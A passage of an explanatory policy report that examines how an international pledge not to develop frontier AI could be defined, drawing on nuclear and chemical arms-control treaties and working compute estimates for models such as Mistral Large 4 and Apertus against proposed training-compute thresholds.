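# Defining what a state gives up when it pledges not to develop frontier AI

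## What a non-development pledge is and what its definition must do

A non-development pledge is a state's binding promise not to develop frontier AI and not to permit anyone within its jurisdiction to develop it. Frontier AI means general-purpose models at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached so far. These models can write, program and work through long tasks on a computer, unlike software that only reads X-rays or forecasts wind. The idea borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. But a nuclear weapon is a physical object, while developing a frontier model is a long industrial process with no natural boundary. The definition must therefore make clear where development begins, both to the state making the pledge and to the states relying on it.

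As of late 2026, no government appears to have pledged not to develop frontier AI. At the United Nations that September, world leaders called for pacing and coordination in AI. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, but asked for "practical solutions". The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from the same month, does not commit any state to give anything up. President Trump and the leaders of six American AI companies signed the one-page document, in which they "believe" that each company "should" adopt controls and audits. A negotiator who had worked on binding agreements with companies for the US foreign-investment committee objected in Homeland Security News Wire (*Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*) that any government lawyer would strike both words. The word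 "will" appears only at the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers expect superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has gone much further in an example agreement (the MIRI draft), which its Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary*, signatories would promise in Article I not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence and not to permit others in their jurisdiction to work towards it. MIRI modelled that article on the NPT. On its own it would settle little, because no inspector can look for "work towards superintelligence". The substance is in Article II, which sets numerical limits, such as 10^24 arithmetic operations for any training run.

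### What a state would get for its promise

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would sign first, and other states would join later. The first two would give up work they are already doing, while nearly all the others would give up only the option to start, which for most of them is remote. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, Stauffacher (2026) counts only a handful of actors in the United States, China and Europe with the energy, computing power, data, talent and capital to develop frontier models. He also says that no low- or middle-income country can fund a frontier training run on its own.

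In an essay about states that stay outside an agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team gives several reasons why a small state's pledge could be worth paying for. A member state can secretly move its research to an unmonitored country, and scarce researchers can emigrate there. Work on chips and algorithms can also continue there, reducing the amount of hardware that a dangerous model needs. Even a harmless outsider costs money to monitor. On this reasoning, a small state's territory matters more than its own laboratories, so the promise not to permit development is the part of the pledge worth paying for.

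In return, the team would offer members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, plus technical help and cost-sharing for poorer states. Outsiders would lose access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and members would ban imports of AI services from outside. The team concedes that it does not know which incentives would apply in the end. Members would also gain security, though its value is harder to measure. Other members would be bound by the same restraint, verified by inspections, and each member could show that it had given no grounds for enforcement. Article XII of the MIRI draft lets signatories respond to credible evidence of a superintelligence project with sanctions and, in the extreme, with cyber or military action.

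A coalition could also start without either superpower. Under some proposals, middle powers that are too weak to win the AI race or stop it alone would restrict AI trade with everyone outside their agreement. They would raise the penalties as outsiders go further in developing AI, until even a superpower would be better off joining. No government has yet said what it would want in return for signing.

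Stauffacher argues that most states will refuse any binding regime if the countries that already have the technology seem to be shutting others out. He points to Article IV of the NPT, which promised peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb, and warns that much of the Global South thinks that promise was not fully kept. A similar promise for AI, he says, would have to be "real, funded, and early". He proposes helping countries adapt open models to their own languages, legal systems, farming and health care; pooling computing power in regional facilities; and funding open models as public goods.

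Stauffacher's binding rules would apply only to systems that are trained with more than 10^26 to 10^27 operations and are also well beyond earlier systems in capability. He does not ask states to renounce development, but his list raises a difficulty for anyone who does. Adapting an open model means retraining it, so a pledge that forbids retraining powerful models could take away the benefit that persuaded the state to sign. The definition of the renounced activity therefore determines part of what the state gives up.

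### How developers make and run a model

A language model is a very long formula whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token.

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest training run. The weights start out essentially random. The training software gives the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual one, and slightly adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. Post-training is all later training that changes the weights. It includes fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a task or style, often with a fairly small set of examples. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and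 the training software strengthens whatever led to success.

In distillation, a developer collects outputs from a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on them. The student acquires some of the teacher's abilities without the developer having to repeat all the work that produced them. The developer doesn't need a copy of the teacher's weights, and ordinary paid access to the model may be enough.

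Inference is running the finished model. It does not change the weights, no matter how long the model runs, and it is nearly all of what the public means by "using AI."

All of this is done with additions and multiplications, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total FLOP its developers used to produce it. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip, reaches 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, or about 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day at full speed. Drafters count other hardware in H100-equivalents. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the treaty proposals published since 2023 and found that most set their threshold in terms of training compute. One reason is that computing power comes from physical chips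 with a concentrated supply chain, which outsiders can detect and count.

### A running example: Mistral Large 4

Mistral Large 4, made by the Paris company Mistral AI, is a convenient test case because anyone can obtain it. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell chips in its European data centres. The company opened a preview on 6 October 2026 and trained the model for three more weeks with reinforcement learning. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, it made the model open-weight on 29 October by publishing the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The licence lets anyone retrain the model and use it commercially, but a firm that wants to sell access to it as a service needs a separate agreement. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said in CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases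 Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* that once the model is out, "it's impossible to contain access".

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that the model has 1.05 trillion weights, of which 52 billion are active for any one token. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* puts the active figure for the preview at 49 to 52 billion. Most of the weights are inactive at any one time because the model uses a design called mixture of experts. It contains 128 specialised sub-networks, and each step uses only four of them, together with one that is always on.

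A drafter needs both the active and the total number of weights. The number of active weights determines the compute per token. Each active weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so inference takes about 2 × 52 billion = 104 billion FLOP per token. Training takes around three times as much per token, since the computer must also work out the corrections to the weights. The total number of weights determines the file size. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the file is about 2.1 terabytes. Lautier gives roughly 610 gigabytes for a version compressed to 4 bits, small enough for a consumer hard drive, and says that four data-centre chips can run it. Mistral needed 3,800 chips to train the model.

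Reasonable people could disagree about whether the Mistral Large 4 preview is a frontier model, and a treaty's definition must settle such cases. The preview scored 38.4 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 52.7, according to Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4*. Several Chinese open-weight models also rank above it. But the preview scored 81.7% on one test of cyber-security work, which Mistral calls the highest result of any model.

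### Four candidate definitions

A pledge can restrict the process at four points. In the table, X and Y stand for thresholds that negotiators would have to set.

| Definition | The state promises not to do this, or permit it | Applied to Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training compute | Train a model with more than X FLOP | Training it was a breach if the total exceeded X; downloading it is not |
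| Limit on capability | Develop a model that scores above Y on agreed tests | The answer changes with the test: well behind the leaders on the general index, at or near the top on one cyber test |
| Ban on fine-tuning and distillation | Fine-tune a frontier model, or train another model on its outputs | Adapting it to a national legal system is a breach if it counts as a frontier model |
| Limit on possession of weights | Hold the weights of a model above an agreed line | If it falls above the line, every downloaded copy is a breach |

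Drafters can combine these. The MIRI draft has one compute limit for training as a whole and a lower one for post-training, and adds restrictions on research.

### What a definition has to do

Most importantly, the definition must cover the dangerous conduct. Stauffacher argues that two dangers justify binding rules: loss of human control over the most advanced systems, and misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. A clause that forbade only those outcomes would apply too late, so drafters forbid an earlier step that tends to lead to them. More training compute usually brings more capability, and more capability can bring more risk. But Scholefield and colleagues note that the link between compute and capability is a pattern observed in past models, not a scientific law. Even a clear definition can therefore miss a model that does harm.

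An outsider, such as an inspector or another state's intelligence service, must also be able to observe a breach. The candidates differ greatly in how easy this is. A big training run is easier to observe than the copying of a file of weights, because it needs chips, electricity and a building, while copying needs only a hard drive. Capability can be observed only by testing the model, and Scholefield and colleagues report that changing the wording of the prompts can shift the results significantly.

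The definition must also account for change over time. If a state promises not to build anything near the best model in the world, the limit rises as the best model improves, and within some years the state may build what it renounced when it signed. A fixed FLOP threshold fails because it doesn't move as algorithms improve, so developers can get the same ability from less compute and build dangerous models below the threshold. Most drafters therefore want regular revision, and the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues collect range from a yearly conference to a change every couple of months.

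If the definition can be revised, it matters who controls the revisions. The MIRI draft lets a technical body update most definitions, subject to veto by an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China and might never add members. A state that joined later would be promising to stay below a limit that two other states control. Stauffacher proposes that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI conduct the review on a fixed timetable. That seems easier for a small state to accept, though slower in an emergency.

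Lastly, the definition should leave ordinary AI use alone. Hospitals, schools and small firms run models, and many adapt them. The MIRI draft expressly permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, and MIRI chose its computing thresholds to exclude most household and personal use. Even so, the draft's rules on monitored chip clusters begin at a size that MIRI itself describes as about that of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. The tests conflict here, because a lower threshold covers more dangerous projects but also more harmless ones, and each harmless project covered makes the bargain worse for the state that signs.

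### Loopholes and hidden breaches

A loophole is conduct that defeats the purpose of the pledge without breaching its words. For example, a pledge might limit only pre-training compute, since specialists disagree, as Scholefield and colleagues record, about whether a threshold should count post-training at all. A state that made this pledge could then download Mistral Large 4, which somebody else pre-trained, and post-train it without limit. The gains can be large. By Lautier's figures, three weeks of reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 28% to 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test in which a model completes tasks by typing commands. (Published scores for the preview vary, with Journal du Net giving 22.7%, so the size of the gain is uncertain.) Closing the loophole would require rewording the pledge, because even better inspection would find no breach.

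A hidden breach is conduct that violates the pledge's wording but that other states are unlikely to detect. The MIRI Technical Governance Team worries that a member could secretly move its research to a country outside the agreement. The MIRI draft clearly forbids this, because members and their citizens may not fund, host or otherwise assist banned research anywhere, but inspectors would have no right to enter the laboratory. To help detect such breaches, the team proposes interviewing researchers, placing auditors inside selected organisations, offering whistleblowers protection and asylum, and sharing intelligence.

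If a state pledged only not to develop frontier AI "within its jurisdiction", the pledge would not cover the same foreign laboratory. Adding a ban on assistance abroad would make the state's support for the laboratory a breach. Other states would then have legal grounds to complain, but the laboratory would be no easier to detect.

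## How earlier treaties defined the thing given up

States have been promising one another not to have or use certain weapons for about a century, and a drafter can borrow from those treaties. A prohibition can cover an object (a nerve agent), an activity (testing a bomb), a quantity (a set number of kilotons) or a purpose (anything done to get a weapon). Most treaties mix these, and so do the candidate definitions for AI. A limit on holding weights covers an object, a ban on fine-tuning covers an activity, and a compute limit allows an activity up to a certain quantity. None of the candidates depends on purpose, which is a little surprising because the main nuclear and chemical weapons treaties both do.

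### Purpose: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In Article II of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA), states without nuclear weapons promise not to accept such weapons, or control over them, from anyone, not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and not to seek or receive help in manufacturing them. The negotiators defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, but they did not define "manufacture". Dalton, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) point out in *Toward a Nuclear Firewall* that the negotiators also did not define "nuclear weapon" or settle what evidence would show that a state was seeking one.

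During the negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, other delegations asked the United States at what point, between the first calculations and a finished device, a bomb programme would breach the treaty. William Foster, who directed the US arms control agency, gave the Senate the American answer in July 1968, and the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) reprints it in full. The United States thought a comprehensive definition impossible, so it offered a test of purpose, under which facts showing that an activity was meant to produce a nuclear explosive "would tend to show non-compliance". Building a prototype would count as non-compliance, and so would making components that have no other use. Enriching uranium for a peaceful programme, stockpiling fissionable material and studying metallic plutonium would not count in themselves, provided that the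 state accepted safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

On this reading, the same centrifuge is lawful or unlawful depending on why the state runs it. In Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008), the physicist James Acton concluded that Foster had allowed almost anything short of building a bomb, as long as inspectors had access and the intent was peaceful. Acton thinks peaceful intent is impossible to determine in practice. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), American officials warned before the treaty was signed that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", then withdraw and quickly build weapons. Article X requires only three months' notice of withdrawal. NTI's *“Peaceful” Nuclear Programs* calls the same worry "safeguarded proliferation".

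Iran is the test case for Article II of the NPT. In 2005 the US State Department concluded that Iran was breaching it by trying to manufacture nuclear weapons. The department inferred this purpose from the breadth of the programme, nearly twenty years of secrecy, covert purchasing and the lack of an economic reason for the work. The Congressional Research Service notes that not all experts accept this way of proving a breach. In 2010 the department called the underlying issues "unresolved", and in 2016 it reported them resolved. By then US intelligence had judged that Iranian military bodies worked on nuclear weapons until the autumn of 2003, and the IAEA had found that Iran once had an organisation suited to coordinating such work. In September 2026 the Research Service still considered it unclear whether Iran had violated the NPT, and the treaty has no procedure for settling the question.

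Although inspectors couldn't observe a state's intentions, they could check its uranium. Article III of the NPT requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material, and the IAEA's board has twice found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. In 2005 the grounds included imported uranium and experiments that Iran had not declared. In 2025 they included Iran's failure to explain uranium particles found at two undeclared sites. The UN Security Council acted on the first finding without ever ruling on whether Iran had broken Article II, the pledge not to acquire nuclear weapons. This is probably the most useful part of the NPT's history for a drafter. The vague pledge became enforceable because the treaty also included a precise duty to account for nuclear material, and failing to account for it was itself a breach.

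Dalton and colleagues tried to make judgments about the purpose of a nuclear programme less arbitrary. They proposed checking each activity against the state's stated reason for it, then comparing the whole programme with what genuine civil programmes normally contain, including anything that is missing. An inspector could do something similar for AI by checking, for example, whether a health ministry that claims to be training a medical model has medical data, clinicians to test the model and a cluster of about the right size. But the method relies on nearly all peaceful nuclear power programmes looking alike. National AI programmes are much newer, and nobody has a settled picture of a normal one.

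### Purpose with quantity: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention had to deal with an even wider overlap with civilian life. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, which armies used to kill soldiers in the First World War. The convention's definition, published by the treaty's inspectorate, the OPCW, therefore counts as a chemical weapon any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, along with its ingredients, unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion.

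The clause about types and quantities does a lot of work. As India's National Authority CWC, in *Fundamental Provisions*, explains, it is an objective element that protects against abuse of the intent element. Suppose a waterworks holds a hundred times the chlorine that its customers' water could need. The manager may sincerely describe it as a disinfectant, and the stock still fails the test. The definition also changes who has to explain. Under Foster's reading of the NPT, an accuser needs facts pointing to a weapon, while under the convention the holder needs a use that fits the stock. (The MIRI draft uses a presumption too, for unauthorised training.)

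Inspectors couldn't apply so broad a definition to every factory, so the convention also has schedules, which are lists of chemicals chosen for declaration and inspection. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* stresses that Article II, not the schedules, determines what counts as a weapon, and that the drafters meant to cover "all known and unknown, and future toxic chemicals". The difference mattered in 2018, when attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent of the Novichok family. Member states added such agents to the schedules only in 2019, but the one used in Salisbury was already a chemical weapon under Article II. The outdated list made a violation easier to hide, but did not make it legal. A compute threshold without a general definition behind it would offer no such protection once it went out of date.

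The drafters set numerical limits for factories. They exempted plants that could make less than one tonne a year, and plants open to inspection where the chemical is an unavoidable by-product making up no more than 3% of output. Capacity means what a plant can produce under the best conditions, as shown by test runs, or its design capacity if there are no test results. Inspectors can check this without relying on the owner's account of what the plant made. The closest equivalent in AI would be to measure how much a cluster could compute in a year rather than how much its logs record.

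The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of chemical weapons excludes general-purpose hardware. It covers equipment "specifically designed for use directly" with chemical munitions. The U.S. government reads "directly" as "solely", so it excludes artillery and aircraft that can also deliver ordinary weapons.

The drafters also could not agree whether a state "controls" a chemical agent made abroad by a company it partly owns. They eventually applied "jurisdiction or control" to places instead of objects, because international law is clearer about who controls a place. A state must answer for everything in places under its jurisdiction or control, and for whatever it owns or possesses elsewhere.

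The Chemical Weapons Convention's exemption for law enforcement caused the longest argument. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosolised anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. States disagreed for almost two decades over whether this kind of use was law enforcement or chemical warfare, until a majority of those voting at a 2021 conference declared that the exemption does not cover aerosolised use of such drugs. An AI pledge with an exemption for "research" or "national security" would invite the same kind of dispute, and AI will probably advance too quickly for states to take two decades to settle it.

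### Quantity alone: 150 kilotons

A numerical cap avoids arguments about purpose, but the parties then argue about measurement. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to carry out underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the Hiroshima bomb. Neither had instruments at the other's test site. Each had to estimate the size of an explosion from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away, with a formula of this form:

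m = a + b × log₁₀(Y)

Here m is the seismic magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. Seismologists obtain a and b from explosions of known yield. The value of b is about 0.75, and a depends on the rock. American scientists knew the yields of tests in Nevada, but the rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries the waves better, so a bomb of the same size produces a higher magnitude there. If an analyst's value for a is too low by 0.3, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and a lawful test of 150 kilotons looks like one of 375.

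The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists blamed the calibration. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site at close range. A new protocol then gave them the right to make such measurements at larger tests, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990, sixteen years after it was signed. The two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, since bomb designers cannot predict a yield exactly. An AI developer has less excuse for exceeding a limit, because it can stop a training run at any moment.

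The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows that caps can work when inspectors are on site. According to the Congressional Research Service, it allowed Iran up to 5,060 centrifuges of the oldest type for enrichment, 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%, and 130 tonnes of heavy water. The negotiators had to specify the type of centrifuge because newer models enrich faster. Drafters of AI agreements count H100-equivalents instead of chips for the same reason. Iran exceeded the heavy-water limit twice in the early years and shipped the surplus abroad. From July 2019, after the United States had left the deal, the IAEA verified that Iran was exceeding other limits, without having to prove Iran's intent. The deal's weakness was that verification depended on access. Iran ended the deal's special monitoring in February 2021, and the agency lost more access after the attacks of 2025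 and 2026. By June 2026 it could no longer report how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was.

### A term left undefined: "nuclear explosion"

Article I of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 commits each state not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. During the talks, some nuclear powers wanted an exception for very small ones, but they dropped that demand and settled on "zero yield", a phrase that appears in their statements but not in the treaty. On the American reading, an experiment breaches the ban if it produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, so scientists may still blow up plutonium with ordinary explosives as long as any chain reaction dies out.

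A limit of zero nuclear yield is one of the hardest to check. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network was built to detect explosions of about one kiloton. It often detects smaller ones, but it cannot detect an experiment in a steel chamber that releases as much energy as a few kilograms of TNT. Since 2019 American officials have accused Russia of experiments with some nuclear yield, and Russia has denied it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a dispute is about the facts or about the meaning of "explosion", which the treaty doesn't define. The treaty has never entered into force, because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. But leaving the term undefined did help the negotiators finish a text, and drafters will be tempted to do the same if governments can't agree on what "frontier AI" means.

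### Design intent: blinding lasers

The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye with ordinary corrective lenses. It applies even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. The protocol defines permanent blindness as irreversible loss of sight, with visual acuity worse than 20/200 using both eyes, but it gives no comparable test for whether a weapon was designed to cause it. Armies may keep lasers that find targets or disable enemy optics, and the protocol does not cover blindness that these lasers cause incidentally.

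Campaigners objected to the exception in the protocol on blinding laser weapons for lasers aimed at optics. Two equally powerful lasers could differ in legal status because of what their designers wrote in a specification, and the protocol provides for no inspectors to read it. It also doesn't prohibit development or production. States adopted it before blinding lasers were in wide military use, and they could accept such a loose text partly because few armies wanted the weapon.

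Design intent is a poor test for general-purpose AI. Engineers do not write an AI's behaviour by hand; it emerges from training, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) observe in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the paper that contains the MIRI draft. A laboratory can therefore produce a model that is good at attacking computer networks without designing it for that, and a pledge against models "specifically designed" for dangerous tasks would not cover it.

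### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were useful because seismologists could not always tell a buried explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

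An invented example shows why the number of inspections mattered. Suppose a country has 50 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors choose which ones to visit at random. If one of the 50 is a secret test, three inspections have a 6% chance of finding it and seven have a 14% chance. If ten are secret tests, three inspections have about a 50% chance of finding at least one, and seven have about an 81% chance. Seven inspections are much better than three at detecting a programme of tests, but they would probably miss a single test. Real inspectors would choose better than at random, but the pattern would remain. This is a problem for an AI agreement because one secret training run could be enough, since the state can copy the resulting weights as often as it likes.

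The negotiators never agreed on how many on-site inspections to allow. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed later in 1963, left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive inspection. Governments had narrowed the prohibition to what they were willing to have checked. An AI pledge could be narrowed in the same way, to very large training runs in known buildings, leaving out fine-tuning and copied weights because checking them would mean reading other people's files.

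### What carries over to software

Large-scale training fits the older treaty models reasonably well, since an inspector can count the chips in a cluster much as one counts centrifuges. It is harder to learn what the chips compute. War on the Rocks draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is fixed and has one obvious use, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and its factory may hold commercial secrets. A training cluster is somewhere between the two. It is as visible as a silo, but companies, universities and the army may all use the same machines, so an inspector checking for banned training may also learn a good deal about their other work.

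Foster's examples mostly do not carry over to AI. He could point to components useful only in a bomb, but prohibited and permitted AI work use the same chips, much of the same code and often the same data. The finished product also has both uses. The same model weights can help a hospital and an attacker, whereas a toxic chemical loaded into a shell can no longer be used as a disinfectant.

Copying is a bigger problem for the analogy. Nuclear safeguards depend on the fact that uranium cannot be in two places. In 2022 inspectors weighed material that Iran had moved from a laboratory and found that the amount did not match Iran's declaration. Copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. Measuring quantity doesn't help either, since one copy is as dangerous as a thousand and there is no equivalent of the one-tonne line. Watching a state destroy its weights would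 prove little, because another copy may exist elsewhere. Applying "jurisdiction or control" to places helps more with a data centre than with a file that can cross a border in an hour. Inspectors could keep accounts of chip-hours, though not of weights, because a chip that spends a day on one job cannot spend the same day on another.

Withdrawal is also a more serious problem for an AI agreement than it was for the NPT. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that a state should give four months' notice before leaving, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. The other members would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. This assumes that the state leaving would still have to build a data centre. A renouncing state that already had a large cluster for permitted work, and a downloaded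 open-weight model to start from, could begin frontier development on the day its notice expired.

A FLOP threshold weakens as algorithms improve, unlike a limit in kilotons, which restricts the same explosive force now as it did in 1974. Scher and colleagues restrict research for that reason, but this makes the definition depend on purpose again. Somebody has to decide which research leads towards superintelligence, and the same mathematics may also make a translation program cheaper to run.

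## Setting a limit on training compute

A compute limit needs only one number, X, the most FLOP that anyone in the renouncing state may use to train a model. Developers can estimate a training run's compute before they start it, so an honest developer can stay below X. They can't be sure of staying below a capability limit in this way, because nobody can test a model before it exists. The difficulties are choosing X, agreeing which operations to count, and accounting for the better models that developers get from the same compute every year.

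### Working out the compute behind a model

*Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) and many other papers estimate training compute with the same short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights active for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The factor is 6 because inference takes 2 FLOP per active weight for each token, and training takes three times as much.

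Apertus, a Swiss model, is a good case to try this on, because public universities and the national supercomputing centre built it and published nearly everything about it. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens of text from 1,811 languages. All the weights are active for every token, so for the larger version:

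C = 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The team's own figure is 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, 7% higher than the short formula gives. It comes from a script that counts the network's operations one by one, including some that the formula leaves out. On either figure, training Apertus 70B took more than six times the compute allowed by a limit of 10^24, but stayed within a limit of 10^25. A Swiss government that had pledged to stay below 10^24 would have had to stop its own universities' training run about 15% of the way through. The smaller version took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and would have stayed within that limit.

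An inspector can also estimate compute from the hardware. The main Apertus run used around 6 million GPU-hours on chips about as fast as an H100. At full speed, those hours would come to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, three times what the training used, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Chip-hours alone therefore give only an upper limit, and an inspector who knew only the hours couldn't tell whether Apertus was above or below 10^25 FLOP. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a much smaller open model, shows a better method. Its developers multiplied the GPU-hours of each training stage by the average speed the chips achieved, which gave 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

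Self-reported compute totals need checking even when nobody is hiding anything. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* lists three training runs that add up to about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, then converts them to about 4,900 GPU-hours at 400 trillion FLOP per second. That many GPU-hours would come to 7 × 10^21 FLOP, so something in the published figures is off by a factor of a thousand. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would make such errors easy to catch. It would require anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP to submit the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total, so inspectors could redo the calculation.

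Mistral Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model with 52 billion active weights. Estimating its training compute from all its weights instead of the active ones would overstate the figure twentyfold. With 52 billion, training crosses 10^24 FLOP after about 3.2 trillion tokens and 10^25 after about 32 trillion. The Apertus team used 15 trillion tokens for a much less ambitious model, so Mistral Large 4 is very probably over the lower limit. An inspector would need to get the token count from the company to determine whether it is also over the higher one.

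### Where proposals and laws draw the line

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements or ways to verify them, and found that four set a numerical limit on training compute. The four are the MIRI draft and three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table lists them alongside two laws already in force.

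| | Training prohibited above | Other duties begin at | Apertus 70B, at 6.7 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 | 10^22 (approval and monitoring) | Prohibited |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | Permitted |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 (licence) | Permitted, no licence needed |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 (licence) | Permitted, no licence needed |
| EU AI Act | No prohibition | 10^25 (notification and risk duties) | Below the threshold |
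| California's SB 53 | No prohibition | 10^26 (transparency duties) | Below the threshold |

The prohibitions differ by a factor of a thousand, enough to change what kind of promise a state is making. A run of 10^27 FLOP would use about 150 times the compute used to train Apertus 70B. Very few states could attempt one, so most would give up nothing by pledging not to, and their pledges would reassure nobody. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would also license everything above 10^25, which makes their proposals stricter than the prohibitions alone. A pledge at 10^24 would rule out projects that a medium-sized country has already completed with public money.

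The EU and California laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, and neither law forbids training a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks, but can contest the presumption. California calls a model above 10^26 FLOP a "frontier model" and requires its developer to disclose how it manages catastrophic risks. If the threshold is too low, these laws give a harmless developer unnecessary paperwork, whereas a pledge would prevent it from training the model at all.

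### Why MIRI's team chose a low number

In a separate post explaining its thresholds, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team says it would have preferred to limit capability directly, but argues that a dangerous model may be impossible to contain by the time anyone can test it.

The main argument for a low limit is that nobody knows how much compute it would take to produce a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs, predict fairly well how accurately a larger model will guess the next token, but they don't show at what point better guessing becomes a dangerous ability. They also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both have been improving quickly. The team compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible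 thing is to brake.

Two further reasons concern timing. The team thought that frontier models at the time might already be close to some dangerous capabilities, since AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out their models substantially helping novices make biological or chemical weapons. It also expected any agreement to take effect only after one or two years, when a 10^24 FLOP training run would produce a more capable model. The limit is a little below the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), two open-weight models that were near the frontier in 2025. Training up to the limit would cost around a million dollars.

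These are good reasons for a low limit, but they don't explain why it should be 10^24 FLOP. Somebody with the same worries could argue for 10^23. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute admits that adopting its number would be a gamble that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough for superintelligence with the algorithms and data available at the time. Ease of inspection favors a higher limit, because inspectors would notice a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips much more easily than a run of 10^24 on 1,000, but the team gave this little weight. A reader who commented on the post predicted that governments would object, because existing law doesn't treat models of that size as frontier models. The same reader suspected that lawmakers had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility and not from an analysis of safety. A state deciding whether to sign has to take the objection seriously, but it also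 has to recognize that the higher legal thresholds are no evidence that models below them are safe.

### How well compute stands in for danger

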